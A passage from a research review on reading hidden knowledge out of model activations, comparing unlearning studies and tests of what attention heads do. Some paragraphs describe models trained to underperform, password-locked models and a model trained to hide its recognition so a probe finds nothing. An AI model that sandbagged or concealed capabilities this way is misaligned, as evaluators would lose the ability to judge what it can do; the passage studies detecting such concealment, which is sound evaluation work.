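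Part of the gap may arise because the researchers trained the readout to recognise correct answers, using other questions, while the external methods had no such training. They define hidden knowledge as an internal score that outperforms every possible external one, but they could test only three external scores. A better way of asking the model to check an answer might narrow the gap.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 attempts were wrong. Their most surprising result is that for 9% of all questions, the readout ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

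These cases are unlikely to come from a readout that simply favours probable answers. The readout's correct training examples were the models' first-choice answers and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so a readout that favoured probable answers would give a low rank to an answer the model never wrote. The readout might still favour some names for reasons unrelated to the question. One could check this by adding the correct answer to the candidate answers for a different question of the same type, such as one about somebody else's record label, and counting how often it ranks first.

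The result also concerns recognition more than recall, because the readout was given the correct answer, as a model is in a multiple-choice test. When Gekhman and colleagues used the readout to pick the best of the 1,000 attempts, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answers that were missing from the attempts. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from 1,000 failed attempts that a model has no information about the answer, but a successful readout wouldn't show that the model could produce it.

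### The conflict over unlearned models

The same question matters more when a developer has deliberately removed dangerous knowledge. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, and Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods leave the information inside the model. Dingeto finds that unlearning can make it unreadable and calls this erasure. The studies used very different tests:

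| Study | Type of model | Test | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Image classifiers | Copy features from the original model into the unlearned one | The later layers can still turn those features into the right label |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Language models | Train a decoder on some of the forgotten answers and test it on others | A trained decoder can write answers that the model does not |
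| Dingeto | Language models | Look for the answer option that stands out in one direction | The model still treats the right option differently |

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned an image network to sort pictures into ten classes and then made it forget one, such as birds. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, to find the features most typical of birds. They then changed each of these features in the unlearned model to

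new value = u + 10(o − u)

where u is its value in the unlearned model and o its value in the original. If o is 2 and u is 0.5, the new value is 15.5, almost eight times the original. After this treatment, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% for two of the unlearning methods.

But the treatment had nearly the same effect on a classifier retrained without any birds, raising its accuracy from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues think the features survive from the network's initial training on a large image collection. They may well be right, but then a positive result doesn't show that unlearning failed, because a model that never learned the class in fine-tuning also gets one. The features also come from the original model, so the test itself supplies much of the answer.

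Only one method showed no recovery in any layer, and it resets some of the network's layers. The lack of recovery shows that the later layers could no longer read the copied features, but the earlier layers may still have been producing them.

Samanta and colleagues show why such a test also needs inputs without the target. They trained small networks to stop reporting a feature, then tried two ways to restore the reporting. Resetting a single number, the output's bias, to its original value let a network detect the feature in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it, with false alarms in 1.1% of the others. Removing the minus sign from negative scores also raised the output, but mostly for inputs that lacked the feature, so the network did worse than guessing. Jang and colleagues report accuracy only on the forgotten class. They could apply the same amplification to pictures of other things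 and count how many the classifier now labels as birds.

Reisizadeh and colleagues worked with language models and looked for whole answers instead of labels. At each layer they trained a decoder, which starts as a copy of the model's output step, on 80% of the forgotten questions and answers and tested it on the remaining 20%. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. An unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

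A weakness of this method is that the decoder can learn facts from its own training. It has a separate weight for each pair of token and activation, about 131 million in Llama 2 7B. One of the test sets has 400 questions about only 20 invented authors. Unless the researchers kept all the questions about each author in either the decoder's training data or its test data, the decoder would have trained on most of the authors in its test and might have guessed some answers from what it had learned about them. The researchers compared the unlearned models with the original, which knew the facts, but not with a model that had never seen them. In their separate retraining test, two unlearned models reproduced the forgotten news articles better than the original had, so the retraining must have taught them something new.

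Dingeto adapted a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For questions the model can answer, Dingeto took the activations at the end of the correct option and subtracted the average for the wrong options. The mean of these differences is a direction w. On a new question, Dingeto treats the option whose activations x give the largest x · w as the one the model recognises.

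The readout still found the answer that a model concealed 85% of the time for a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, and 93% of the time for one that other researchers had trained to answer properly only when given a password. After unlearning with a method called RMU, the readout's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%. On questions the model had never been able to answer, its accuracy was 35%, which is too close to 39% to tell the two apart.

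Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if retraining might. By this report's definitions, knowledge is still in the model if retraining recovers it without teaching it, so Dingeto's "erasure" includes deep access failures. The readout also can't distinguish knowledge that a model has lost from knowledge it never had.

RMU pushes the activations for forbidden topics away from their normal values at chosen layers, which could explain much of the remaining disagreement. A single direction could then fail even if the information survived in a different form, while a decoder trained on the displaced activations could adapt to them.

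The two studies overlap most closely on Zephyr-7B, where both tested RMU on dangerous biology. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered substantial information there. Dingeto's readout fell from 91% to 46%, which leaves about a third of the original score after correction for guessing. That remainder is partly due to the tendency of even questions the model doesn't know the answer to to score above chance, but it still means the results conflict less than the words "erasure" and "leakage" suggest.

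Someone could settle the rest by running both readouts on an unlearned model and on a model that never had the knowledge, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. If the decoder could produce the held-out answers for the first model but not the second, the information must have survived unlearning in a form that Dingeto's direction misses. If it did equally well on both, the decoder was probably learning or guessing the answers itself.

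None of this would help much with a model trained to defeat the test. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition, and the readout fell to the level seen for questions the model doesn't know, although it could still answer 71% of the questions when given its trigger. So if an evaluator suspects deliberate withholding, a readout that finds nothing is poor evidence that the model has lost the capability.

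### Necessity, decodability, repair and transfer

Even when a readout finds something, the model may not use it. Dingeto tested whether it does by adding the direction w to the activations of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction clearly has some influence on the model's choice, although the intervention failed about four times out of five.

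Quirke goes further and separates four claims that researchers often run together when they say that part of a model performs some role:

- *Necessity.* Disabling the part harms the behaviour.
- *Decodability.* A readout can find the relevant information in the part's activity.
- *Repair.* After the part has been disabled, putting back its normal activity for the same prompt restores the behaviour.
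- *Transfer.* Moving its activity into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

Quirke tested attention heads on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The clock-time results for Qwen2.5-7B show how a part of a model can pass the first three tests but fail the fourth.

Disabling five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts its probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop for any other kind of prompt was 0.486, which leaves about 62%. The heads were therefore necessary and fairly selective. Readouts of Qwen's selected heads also identified the type of task with 77–91% accuracy. Restoring the most important head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored only during the answer.

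This head may signal whether to add or subtract. To test that, Quirke moved its activity from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. By itself, this result suggests that the head does signal the operation.

The control used a pair of prompts that asked for the same operation. Moving the activity between them could not change the operation, yet the rise was 1.338, slightly larger than before. Other candidate answers also became more probable. The head was passing on something broader about the first prompt, such as its numbers or format, rather than the instruction to add. This is not very surprising, because the head is in the first layer, where its input contains little more than the individual words.

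Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer. The models may still have a reusable signal for each operation. The method did detect known signals of this kind when the second prompt left the task open. But when the second prompt asked for a different operation, as in the main experiment, the method succeeded only in a tiny network built for the purpose, and only in one of three training runs. The signal may also be spread over parts of the model that Quirke did not test.

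The same problem arises when an evaluator uses an original model to repair a compressed one. Suppose that copying a few heads' activity from the original restores the answer to a question about benzene. The copied activity may have supplied what compression removed, or it may have contained the answer itself, as the bird features probably did. To find out which, the evaluator should repeat the repair with activity the original produced for a question about a different compound. If the benzene answer still returns, the heads were supplying something general that the compressed model needed to retrieve what it had stored. If the model gives the answer for the other compound, the heads were carrying the answer, and the first repair is no evidence that the compressed model still stored the benzene answer.
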